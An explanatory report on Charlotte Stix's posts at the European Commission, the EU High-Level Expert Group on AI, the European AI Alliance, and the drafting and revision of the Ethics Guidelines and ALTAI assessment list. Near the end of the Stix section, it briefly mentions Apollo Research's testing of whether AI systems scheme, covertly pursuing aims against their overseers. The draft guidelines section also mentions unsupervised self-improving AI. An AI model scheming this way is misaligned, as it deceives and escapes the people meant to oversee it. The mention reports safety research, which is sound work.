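# Charlotte Stix, the European AI Alliance and the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

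## Stix's posts at the European Commission

Charlotte Stix is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should steer artificial intelligence. She held two posts at the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. In 2017–2018 she was a programme officer in its robotics and AI unit. She was later Coordinator of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), a panel of outsiders who advised the Commission from June 2018 to July 2020 and wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines). Some accounts instead call her the 2018–2019 coordinator of the European AI Alliance (the Alliance), a public forum that the Commission opened alongside the expert group, but both the body and the years do not match the first-hand sources.

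### The 2018 strategy and the expert group

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, after the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, had asked for a European approach to AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes a plan with three pillars: more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The Commission planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI research and innovation between 2018 and 2020, 70% more than before, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2019).

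DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, invited applications for the expert group on 9 March 2018, before the strategy was published. The Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members, who would serve for two years with their travel costs covered but no fee. Members would sit in a personal capacity, represent an interest shared by several organisations, or represent a single organisation such as a company, university or trade union. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 experts on 14 June, as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

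Stix counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. These numbers changed slightly as members left and others from a reserve list took their seats. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Of those last ten, six represented civil society and four represented public bodies.

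Under the call, the group was to advise on the medium- and long-term questions that AI raises, help the Commission reach a wider public through the Alliance, and propose ethics guidelines. It produced two documents in its first year. The Guidelines, published in April 2019, were for people who develop, deploy and use AI systems, and the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019 were for EU institutions and national governments. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, and the group closed in July 2020 after delivering two more documents.

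Smuha and the Commission both call the expert group independent, and its experts were free to reach their own conclusions. Members who sat in a personal capacity had to act independently and in the public interest, and the group's documents expressed its own opinion. The Commission stated in the call that the group's deliverables would not bind it to any follow-up. But DG CONNECT controlled most of how the group was run. It selected the members, appointed the chair, convened the meetings, and could replace anyone who missed two in a row.

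### Members, chair, rapporteurs and coordinator

A coordinator's role fits within the procedures of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group's rules of procedure left decisions to its members, who adopted texts by consensus as far as possible and otherwise by simple majority. Outvoted members could have their reasons for dissent annexed to the text. The chair was responsible for the agenda and approved the minutes. DG CONNECT appointed Pekka Ala-Pietilä chair at the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, when the group also split into two working groups, one for each document. Lucilla Sioli, the DG CONNECT director responsible for AI, described the arrangement that September (Sioli, in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*).

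A rapporteur is a member who takes charge of all or part of a text. Under the call, members were expected to take on this role when needed. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, for instance, was co-rapporteur for the assessment list, the questions at the end of the Guidelines that an organisation uses to check its own AI system. She came from outside the Commission, as director-general of DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association that published *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

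The rules of procedure contain no post of coordinator. They do provide for a secretariat from DG CONNECT, and Smuha, who held the title of coordinator herself, places the job in that department. The sensible inference is that the coordinator was the person, or the leading person, behind the secretariat. Its duties were concrete:

- announce meeting dates at least 30 days ahead, and send a draft agenda at least seven days ahead;
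- circulate the documents on which members had to comment, also with seven days' notice;
- draft the minutes, which members could comment on before the chair approved them;
- keep the attendance list, and help the working groups to organise workshops.

With 52 members, this was a lot of work. According to the call, the group would meet four to seven times a year. Smuha reports that it met nine times in the nine months before it adopted the Guidelines, including twice in February 2019, and that much of the exchange between meetings took place online. The rules allowed shorter notice in urgent cases, and the secretariat was probably tempted to use this exception given how often the group met.

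So a coordinator did not vote on the Guidelines or sign them. It is less clear whether a coordinator could influence the text. Whoever circulates drafts and writes up discussions can affect what members notice, and a group on a deadline relies on the people who organize its papers. But the group's deliberations were confidential, and the published rules give the secretariat no role in deciding what a document should contain. Calling a coordinator an author of the Guidelines would require further evidence.

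The title could also be confused with that of other Commission staff. According to a European Commission document on the European Ombudsman's website, every department has expert group coordinators, who give first-level support on setting up and running all of its groups. Smuha and Stix each coordinated a single group.

### The European AI Alliance

The Commission opened the Alliance on 14 June 2018, the day it appointed the experts. Anyone could join the Alliance by registering on its website, whereas the expert group had 52 seats and a selection procedure. Members could start discussions, write blog posts, share documents and attend events, and the Commission promised that their contributions would feed into the expert group's recommendations. The Alliance eventually had more than 4,000 members. About 500 members came to the first annual assembly in June 2019, and more than 1,900 people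 took part in the second, online in October 2020.

The Commission has given opposite accounts of whether the expert group steered the AI Alliance or the Alliance steered the group. In its 2018 call, the Commission wrote that the expert group "shall steer the AI Alliance's work". The same sentence appeared in its register of expert groups, which EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces. On a later page, *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission wrote that it had created the Alliance to steer the expert group. The earlier wording deserves more weight because it was part of the group's mandate. The Alliance had no decision-making power in either version.

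In September 2018, before a workshop of the expert group, the Commission asked Alliance members for their views on five topics, including trusted AI, transparency and the infrastructure that European AI would need. Commission staff put the forty replies into a single file and presented it to the experts, as Sioli later told the Alliance. DG CONNECT thus relayed the forum's views to the group, and anyone working in the secretariat would have dealt with both.

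The Alliance continued for about five years after the expert group ended. In October 2025 the European Commission launched a successor, the Apply AI Alliance, which it describes as building on the "former European AI Alliance".

### Stix's posts in order

Stix studied philosophy and cognitive science in London and spent 2016–2017 as a policy officer at the World Future Council, an organisation that advocates for future generations. A speaker's CV, European Forum Alpbach's *Charlotte Stix*, lists her first Commission post as "Programme Officer, AI and Robotics Unit", at DG CONNECT in Luxembourg, from 2017 to 2018. Two later biographies, Knowledge4Innovation's *Charlotte Stix* and Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Charlotte Stix*, give her title as "Policy Officer". "Programme officer" is the safer title because the CV is the earliest of the three sources and the only one that gives years. It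 also fits her work there, which was apparently looking after funded projects.

Those projects totalled €18 million, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, which adds that she contributed to the EU's AI strategy as the unit's youngest-ever member. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the same figure in the same words. Both texts evidently come from one original, probably written by Stix herself, so they count as one piece of evidence. By 2021, the Gesellschaft für Informatik's version had "led over 18 million" instead of "oversaw a total of €18 million". The earlier, more modest wording is preferable. The €18 million is a little over 1% of what the Commission planned to spend on AI research in 2018–2020.

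It is unclear how much Stix contributed to the strategy. She worked in the robotics and AI unit in Luxembourg around the spring of 2018, when the unit received hand-delivered applications to the expert group. But her CV lists only years, so she may have left before the strategy appeared in April, and no biography connects her with recruiting the experts.

Later in 2018, or perhaps while the Commission post was ending, Stix became a research associate and policy officer at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies the long-term effects of AI. She worked there on how technologists and policymakers can cooperate. At the same time she advised Element AI, a Montreal start-up, on European AI policy. She held both positions in March 2019, when she published her survey of European AI initiatives, whose title page gives no Commission affiliation for her.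 She also doesn't write like an insider in the survey, since she remarks that it was still unclear what the final Guidelines, then weeks away, would look like, when a coordinator would have been sending out the drafts.

The person doing so was almost certainly Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at the Belgian university KU Leuven. In the author note to her article, which a law journal accepted for publication in August 2019, Smuha wrote that she "was the coordinator" of the expert group at DG CONNECT. The note gives no dates, but the past tense means that she had left the post by August. Her article follows the drafting from the first meeting in June 2018 to the last hour of the final one in March 2019, and reads as though she attended the meetings.

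Stix came after her as Coordinator of the expert group. The best evidence is a footnote in Stix (2021), *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, where she wrote that she was Coordinator while writing the paper and that she used no information from that work in it. She submitted the paper in June 2020, when she was also a doctoral candidate at Eindhoven University of Technology. Her name also appears in the imprint of the European Commission's revised *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which came out in July 2020 as the group's mandate ended. When Knowledge4Innovation (2020) introduced her as a speaker that December, she no longer held the post.

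No source gives the month she started. Given her survey, she cannot have started much before April 2019. She probably started after Smuha left, which points to the second half of 2019, though early 2020 is also possible. Her time as Coordinator most likely ended with the group itself in July 2020, and had certainly ended by December. On any of these dates, she arrived after the public consultation on the draft Guidelines closed in early 2019, but in time for at least the last stage of work on the assessment list.

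No first-hand source gives Stix a role in running the Alliance. None of the five biographies mentions the forum, although three date from her Cambridge years, when a 2018–2019 post at the Alliance would have been current or very recent. The European Commission's report *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020) lists a DG CONNECT mailbox for the Alliance, separate from the expert group's, and names no contact person, but this is weak evidence about 2018. The mistake of giving her such a role is easy enough to explain, since the same department ran both bodies, most descriptions of both include "European" and "AI", and the expert group's Coordinator would have dealt with input from the Alliance.

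Stix is now Chief Governance Officer of Apollo Research, which tests whether advanced AI systems scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims that conflict with those of the people in charge of them.

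## The public consultation on the draft Guidelines, 2018–2019

The expert group (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018, less than six months after it first met. The experts called it a working document and asked the public to help them finish it. The imprint lists Nathalie Smuha, "AI HLEG Coordinator", as the contact, so she held that post when the consultation opened. Stix was then at Cambridge.

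### The December draft

In the draft, the experts said Trustworthy AI had two components. It should have an "ethical purpose", meaning it should respect fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core principles, and it should be technically robust.

The first chapter derived five principles from fundamental rights: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and what its makers intend. The experts took the list from AI4People, a research project that had condensed about 45 earlier principles into four and then added explicability. They also tried to show how a developer can act on a right. In their example, human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, which leads to the practical value of informed consent. The second chapter turned the principles into ten requirements,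 and the third turned those into a preliminary assessment list.

The first chapter ended with five "critical concerns":

- identifying people without their consent;
- covert AI systems, which people may mistake for human beings;
- mass scoring of citizens by public authorities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- potential longer-term concerns.

The last heading covered artificial consciousness, machines that form and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful. They also admitted that they had not agreed on how serious the five concerns were, and asked respondents for specific input on them. Their other, more technical requests were for further methods for achieving Trustworthy AI, further items for the assessment list, and advice on applying the list to healthcare, driving,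 insurance and law enforcement.

### From the web form to the drafters

Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, issued the invitation: "Please join the European AI Alliance and let us have your feedback!" The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a notice from an Irish association of charities, passed it on with a deadline of 18 January. This was a tight deadline, as it gave respondents only one month, which included Christmas. The Commission later extended it to 1 February, though no source gives a reason.

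Gabriel's invitation blurred the practical distinction between taking part in the Alliance and responding to the consultation. The Alliance's website hosted the consultation's online form alongside its forum and blogs. Only comments submitted through the form counted as formal responses to the draft, and people could fill it in without joining the Alliance, as Smuha points out.

A forum post could reach an expert who happened to read it, but the group had no process for considering it as a response. For example, under *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*, a January 2019 post on the European Commission's own blog, a reader named Eberhard Schnebel left a long criticism of the draft. He argued that using ethics to ensure compliance with rights confuses ethics with law. Four days later, on the last day of the consultation, Jola Dervishaj thanked him and invited him to submit his comments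 through the form "so the AI HLEG can consider them". He had until the end of that business day to do so.

The form drew 506 contributions, according to Rugani's *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (2023). CLAIRE, a network of European AI research laboratories, had nine specialists in ethics, law and social issues write an official response, and its members also sent in many individual ones, so the total should not be read as 506 separate points of view.

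After 1 February the group met on only four days: 14 February, 28 February, and 18 and 19 March, when it settled the final text. That was too little time for 52 people to discuss 506 responses one by one, so someone must have sorted and condensed them first. The secretariat most likely did this, since Commission staff had already compiled the Alliance's replies for the September workshop. Neither Smuha nor Rugani describes this step.

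Representatives of the member states, who met the experts on 22 January, also asked for more guidance on the Guidelines' non-binding status and their relation to existing regulation. Members of the group kept raising points of their own as well.

On 8 April 2019 the group published the final Guidelines and, on the Alliance's website, a summary of the criticisms and how the experts had dealt with them. The Commission published the responses of everyone who had agreed to publication. In a policy paper adopted the same day, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), it reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the Guidelines.

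### What changed in the final text

The five principles became four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The experts dropped beneficence because, according to Rugani, they did not think doing good was a moral duty in every case, and they gave fundamental research as an example. Improving individual and collective wellbeing remained a goal of Trustworthy AI. Smuha counts beneficence among the points the group argued about most.

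The experts reduced the ten requirements to seven, which the report calls the key requirements. They mostly merged related items, and they added one.

| Key requirement, April 2019 | Requirements in the December 2018 draft |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance |
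| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The draft mentioned the environment only briefly, under the principle of doing no harm. In the final version, the experts asked developers to treat the environment and other sentient beings as stakeholders, and to consider a system's effects on society and democracy.

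The place of law changed more fundamentally. Numerous respondents complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics by including compliance with regulation in "ethical purpose". At worst, Smuha writes, this seemed to suggest ethics washing, the use of ethical declarations to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the document and remove that risk. Lawfulness became a separate component of trustworthy AI, alongside ethics and robustness. The experts also restated, more firmly than in December, that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation. This change has the best-documented link to the consultation, since Smuha identifies the complaint, the people who acted on it and the result.

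Respondents also asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the experts added a section on such trade-offs. Others found the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" too narrow, because they thought a framework for Europe should cover every AI system used there, wherever it was built. Another objection was that only people can be trusted, not machines. The experts responded with a paragraph explaining that they meant the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, still called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

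The critical concerns became less prominent in the April version of the Guidelines. The December draft had put them at the end of the chapter on rights and principles. In April, according to the law-firm blog post *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on Inside Privacy, they came at the end of the third chapter, after examples of the good that AI could do, such as climate action. They still included covert systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons.

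The experts reduced the longer-term concerns to a footnote, where they recorded that some of them took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The consultation had not settled the disagreement, because the public was as divided as the group. According to Smuha, the experts widely accepted that long-term risks should be assessed, but argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether artificial general intelligence was such a risk.

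### One submission against the final text

In its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Humanist Federation, an umbrella body for humanist associations, made requests specific enough to check whether they were met. It first disputed the experts' claim that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole", finding no convincing evidence for this in the draft. It argued that zero risk does not exist, and that only a democratic process can settle how much risk a society should accept.

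Its main proposal followed from this concern. It wanted a third component of Trustworthy AI, requiring that a system also be "socially controlled on an ongoing basis". A European observatory would exercise this control and collect incident reports from users, as similar bodies already do in aviation and nuclear power. The third component in the final text is lawfulness instead. The experts also widened robustness to include a social perspective and made effects on society part of a key requirement. These changes slightly address the federation's concern, but they leave the checking largely to the organisations that build and use AI, and the key requirements include no observatory.

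The federation wanted a stronger rule on explanations. The draft allowed people to request evidence about how a system had reached a decision, but the federation thought they should get intelligible explanations without having to ask. The experts kept explanations on request in the final Guidelines, writing that people should be able to demand one when a system has a decisive impact on their lives.

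The federation wanted people to be able to intervene at all times, especially when lives are in danger, and human agency and oversight comes first in the final list of requirements. But the experts had already included a requirement for human oversight in the draft, with questions about a stop button in its assessment list, so the similarity between the submission and the final text doesn't show that the federation influenced it.

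Overall, the final text moved slightly towards the federation on society's role and hardly at all on its two most distinctive requests. Even a close match would not prove that a submission caused a change, because hundreds of others had responded, the member states had met the group, and the experts had their own reasons for revising. The new "lawful" component, for example, is hard to attribute, since respondents and member states had both raised the relation between the Guidelines and the law.

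Working directly with a drafter did not guarantee influence on the final text either. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, commented on the draft in January and then worked with Metzinger on passages for the final version. The day after the Guidelines were published, Häggström reported in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019) that none of these passages had been included.

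### Red lines and the weight of industry

Metzinger's main complaint was about a dispute within the group that the public never saw. He told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had first asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and covert AI. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

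The December draft already calls the same subjects "critical concerns" and does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". The dispute over the wording must therefore have been mostly settled before the consultation opened. Respondents could complain that the list was weak, but nobody outside the group had the chance to defend the original version. The European Humanist Federation found it "highly alarming" that the experts could not agree on the list.

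Metzinger called the outcome ethics washing. He said that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws, and that politicians sometimes join in. He also said that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. This is an overstatement, since the experts wrote that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and that a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But he has a point that such principles constrain companies less than specific bans would, because a company can more easily persuade itself that its product respects human dignity than explain away a ban on citizen scoring.

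Critics blamed the group's composition. Counting both companies and trade associations, Klöver and Fanta found 26 industry representatives, half of the group, and only four specialists in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, herself a member, called the group "too industry-dominated". She noted that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. Pachl also said that DIGITALEUROPE's Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

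Smuha defends the process on several grounds. The Commission wanted companies in the group because they would have to apply the Guidelines. The members adopted the text by consensus, so no stakeholder group could impose its views on the rest, and nobody, including Metzinger and Pachl, used the right to dissent. She adds that on the most disputed points, such as artificial general intelligence and beneficence, the split was often not between industry and everyone else.

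Her last argument holds up well for the longer-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta, who are critical of industry here, report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if that section stayed in. The argument from consensus is weaker. Consensus protects a minority from having a text forced on it, but it also lets a determined minority keep something out, and a few firm objections can block a red line. A vote would not have helped much, as 26 of 52 members are enough to prevent a majority. Smuha is also defending work that she coordinated, though this does not make her facts wrong.

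Some critics objected that the Guidelines were non-binding, but Smuha's reply is convincing. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. In their Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, the same experts called on the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban social scoring by public authorities and, with limited exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public. Two of the red lines dropped from the Guidelines thus became proposed law, which counts against the idea that the Guidelines were a way of avoiding regulation, though some companies may have hoped they would be.

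Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He repeated this judgement in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, calling the Guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" but still the "best thing we have on the planet right now". The frustration continued into spring 2020, when two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its White Paper on AI, as Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports.

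### The Alliance as public participation

Rugani's article, sometimes called the Bologna study, appeared in a University of Bologna journal, though he teaches at Pisa. He adopts an earlier description of the Alliance as the best example of participatory democracy in European AI policy, and links it to Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges the EU's institutions to consult citizens and associations. He concludes that the experts took up many of the suggestions they received on the draft Guidelines, and that the consultation led them to a broader and more ambitious approach.

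For the claim about ambition he cites Andrea Renda, a member of the expert group, who was in a position to know but was also judging his own group's work. Rugani goes further and writes that the Alliance "literally steered" the group. His source is the Commission's later web page about the Alliance, which contradicts the group's original mandate. He lists changes between the draft and the final text, but he does not trace them to individual responses or ask participants whether they felt heard. His article is better evidence of what the Commission invited people to do than of how much influence they had.

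He also gives the Alliance credit that partly belongs to an ordinary consultation. The experts formally collected the 506 responses to the draft through a form that anyone could use, not through the forum, which was the new part of the Alliance.

Rugani distinguishes two purposes for the Alliance, making EU decisions more democratic and giving the institutions access to expertise they lack. He thinks the second probably prevails in AI, a subject that most citizens find hard to follow. CLAIRE's nine specialists fit this second purpose well, as does the draft itself, in which the experts asked for technical methods and checklist items as well as views on what AI should never do. Rugani recommends turning the Alliance into a permanent channel through which the people affected by AI could help decide which systems the EU should ban or strictly regulate.

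## The trial of the assessment list, 2019–2020

The Guidelines of April 2019 ended with a pilot version of the assessment list. The experts wanted to settle its wording only after organisations had tried it out. Bonefeld-Dahl, the list's co-rapporteur, said in DIGITALEUROPE's statement that the group itself had chosen this step. She called it an "agile policy sandboxing exercise", meaning that companies, public bodies and citizens would use the list and report any problems.

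The trial opened on 26 June 2019. The law firm Wiggin (2019) reported that over 300 organisations had expressed interest by then. The experts presented their first year's work to the first Alliance assembly that month, and the European Commission then extended their mandate by a year. The extension gave them time to run the trial, revise the list, and write a fourth document on how their policy recommendations might apply to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

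The list was voluntary, but respondents had reason to take it seriously, because they might have been commenting on a future legal duty. On the day the trial opened, the group also published its Policy and Investment Recommendations, in which, according to Inside Privacy's summary (2019), it urged policymakers to consider a mandatory Trustworthy AI assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

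### Three ways to respond

The experts collected feedback in three ways:

- two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, which stayed open until 1 December 2019;
- fifty in-depth interviews, for which organisations could volunteer when they registered;
- a space on the Alliance where members could share good practice.

The forum thus had a formal role, which it had lacked during the consultation on the draft Guidelines, when only comments sent through the web form counted. That role was still narrow. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the Alliance as the place to share best practices on achieving trustworthy AI, while feedback on the list went through the survey.

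The interviews were meant to show what the list would involve in different sectors. AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) said the experts would choose interviewees from the public and private sectors. But DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* says the fifty interviews were with "selected companies". If that is accurate, the most detailed of the three channels mostly gathered the views of businesses.

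A few days before the survey closed, over 450 stakeholders had registered, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *Is your AI trustworthy?*. The Commission later reported that more than 350 took part. These rounded figures suggest that roughly a fifth of those who registered never sent anything. The Commission did not break its total down by channel or type of organisation.

### What respondents found unclear

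*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an AI HLEG website that hosts the revised list, gives the four headings under which the experts sorted the criticism: feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and best practices. These are too broad to show what annoyed people, so individual submissions are more useful.

Allied for Startups (2019), a lobby group, consulted its 46 member associations and wrote to the experts in November. It picked out four questions that needed more explanation. They asked whether an organisation had:

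- considered the potential impact or safety risk to the environment or to animals;
- carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, where a system might harm such rights;
- made sure that a system signals that its social interaction is simulated and that it cannot understand or feel;
- set up a mechanism to identify the interests and values a system affects, and the trade-offs between them.

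The group pointed out that in many start-ups the founder is also the compliance officer, the director of operations and the HR manager. It asked for a list that followed the stages of product development, showed users at the start which categories applied to them, and led to actions they could take. It also wanted the experts to focus on problems specific to AI, such as biased data, and to leave out matters of good product design, especially where other laws already covered them.

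Allied for Startups had a fair complaint about clarity, though it also had an obvious interest in fewer questions, since its stated aim was to reduce the cost of building trustworthy AI. A founder who reads the question about interests and values cannot tell whose interests count or what sort of mechanism would be enough. The question about fundamental rights applies only where a system might harm those rights, but the founder would need the assessment to find out whether it might.

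The AI and cybersecurity task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, reviewed the whole list more systematically. In *Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List (Pilot Version)*, Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020) counted 131 items. The task force checked whether each item referred to existing legislation or only to moral principles, whether it suited different levels of risk, and whether developers and small firms could easily measure and implement it. It also considered whether the experts had recognised that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from traditional cyberattacks. Pupillo and his co-authors sympathised with the experts, who had to produce "a simple checklist for a complex issue".

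The task force published its report on 22 January 2020, seven weeks after the survey closed. It still presented the report to Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, and received very positive feedback, according to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that contributed to the report.

Neither Allied for Startups nor the task force described using the list on a working AI system. Allied for Startups commented on the wording, and the task force judged the items on paper. The interviews may have gone further, but at least some of the feedback the experts received was hardly the result of a trial.

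### The revised list

The experts had promised a new version for early 2020 but published it on 17 July, as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), together with a prototype web tool. On the ALTAI website they describe the new list as shorter and more consistent, with fewer overlaps and fewer adjectives open to interpretation. They also separated legal obligations from recommendations and let users skip questions that did not apply.

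It is unclear how much shorter the list became. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, gives ALTAI 63 questions, less than half the pilot version's 131 items. But many ALTAI questions have sub-questions, so the two counts probably do not measure the same thing. For example, the questions on human agency and oversight are numbered 1 to 11, but *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide, counts 19.

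That requirement also shows how the content changed. In April 2019 it had three parts: fundamental rights, human agency, and human oversight. In ALTAI the experts moved fundamental rights into a separate assessment, to be done before the seven requirements. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces their sample questions, which cover whether the system could discriminate against people, whether it respects children's rights, and whether it protects personal data and freedom of expression and assembly. Most of these come with a follow-up about how the organisation tests for harm and corrects it. This fixes the flaw in the April question, because a founder no longer has to know in advance whether rights are at stake.

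The two remaining parts cover a system's effect on its users and human oversight of it. In the first, the experts ask whether users could mistake the system for a human, rely on it too much, or form an unhealthy relationship with it. The last concern also appeared in the April question on simulated social interaction. In the second, an organisation states which of three oversight arrangements it uses. A human can intervene in every decision ("in the loop"), intervene during design and monitor the system in operation ("on the loop"), or oversee its overall activity and switch it off if needed ("in command"). Further questions cover training for the overseers, detection of harmful effects, and a way to abort an operation.

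*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of ALTAI on SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. Two of the researchers drafted answers to its questions, two others refined them with ethics in mind, and four engineers from industry checked the result.

In response to the question about over-reliance, the researchers suggested a dashboard light to show the driver whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for. On the question about aborting an operation, they found that SMIRK, which acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, has no procedure for a person to stop a decision at that moment. They concluded that its developers would need proper training in oversight. Questions about social relationships did not apply to a braking system, and a supplier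 of car parts could not on its own answer the larger questions about society and the environment.

Borg and colleagues found most of ALTAI usable, but asked for less redundancy and for versions suited to particular industries and to different stages of a product's life. Allied for Startups had asked for something close to the stage-specific versions in 2019, and the experts believed they had already dealt with overlaps. The revision therefore improved individual questions more than it changed the design. A single list for every kind of AI system will always contain questions irrelevant to a given user, and skipping them only partly solves this.

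Later users had mixed experiences. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for healthy ageing, called the web tool reliable and easy to use. It also cites an earlier study in which researchers were unsure how far the tool's recommendations applied to their work.

ALTAI never became mandatory, and no certification scheme existed when it came out, but people still use it. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) built a training course for engineers and ethics reviewers around ALTAI's seven requirements. In pilot sessions, participants had trouble deciding which requirement a given problem belonged to. Prégent and Grinbaum also added a portfolio of technical and organisational measures, because practitioners who can recognise an ethical problem are often unsure what to do about it. Allied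 for Startups had identified much the same gap when it asked for questions that lead to action.

### Stix's part in the work

Stix is documented as Coordinator in June and July 2020, at the end of this process. She probably also held the post for most of the revision, and perhaps for the last months of the survey. The group had announced the trial by April 2019, before she became Coordinator, when Smuha most likely still held the post.

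No source connects Stix with a particular change to the questions. She may well have handled much of the feedback, but crediting her with shaping ALTAI would be a guess.

### The Alliance after the expert group

According to AI4Europe, the Alliance's initial purpose was to give the expert group feedback. The Commission kept the forum open after the group's mandate ended in July 2020.

The European Commission had already used the forum for its own consultation, on the White Paper on AI of February 2020, while the group was still at work. The White Paper set out the Commission's plans for AI policy and regulation. The consultation drew over 1,215 contributions, including 400 position papers, through an online questionnaire and the Alliance's channels. The Commission does not say how many came through the Alliance, so the total is weak evidence of the forum's reach. According to Agence Europe's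 *Publication of final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission published the results on the same day as ALTAI. Participants discussed the findings at the second assembly, held online that October.

Later assemblies became more like ordinary policy conferences. The Commission organised the third in September 2021 with Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, under the title "High-Level Conference on AI: From Ambition to Action". It held two smaller events in 2022 and planned the fourth assembly with the Spanish government for November 2023 in Madrid. In April 2025 its web page about the Alliance still listed the Madrid meeting as a future event, with none after it. This suggests that the forum was no longer a priority, though the page may just have been poorly maintained.

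The Commission replaced the European AI Alliance with the Apply AI Alliance in October 2025. The new forum is also open to everyone, including individual citizens, but it is mainly about getting AI used, whereas members of the old Alliance commented on what trustworthy AI should mean, at least while the expert group was writing about it. Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance* describes workshops for particular sectors, annual consultations, and continuing discussion of how organisations adopt AI and the obstacles they face. The Commission is also setting up an AI Observatory to coordinate the workshops, track public and private investment in AI, and study the technology's effects on sectors and labour markets.

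By May 2026 the successor, the Apply AI Alliance, had a working website, run by DG CONNECT like the old one, with sections for events, news and a "Community Exchange Platform". Much of the content came from the old site. The European Commission's *Events tagged with "strategy"* lists only an online seminar from November 2019, now under the Apply AI Alliance's name. Across the site, 43 events were tagged as part of that old seminar series, and 11 were tagged with the new Apply AI Strategy.

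## What Stix has written about the process

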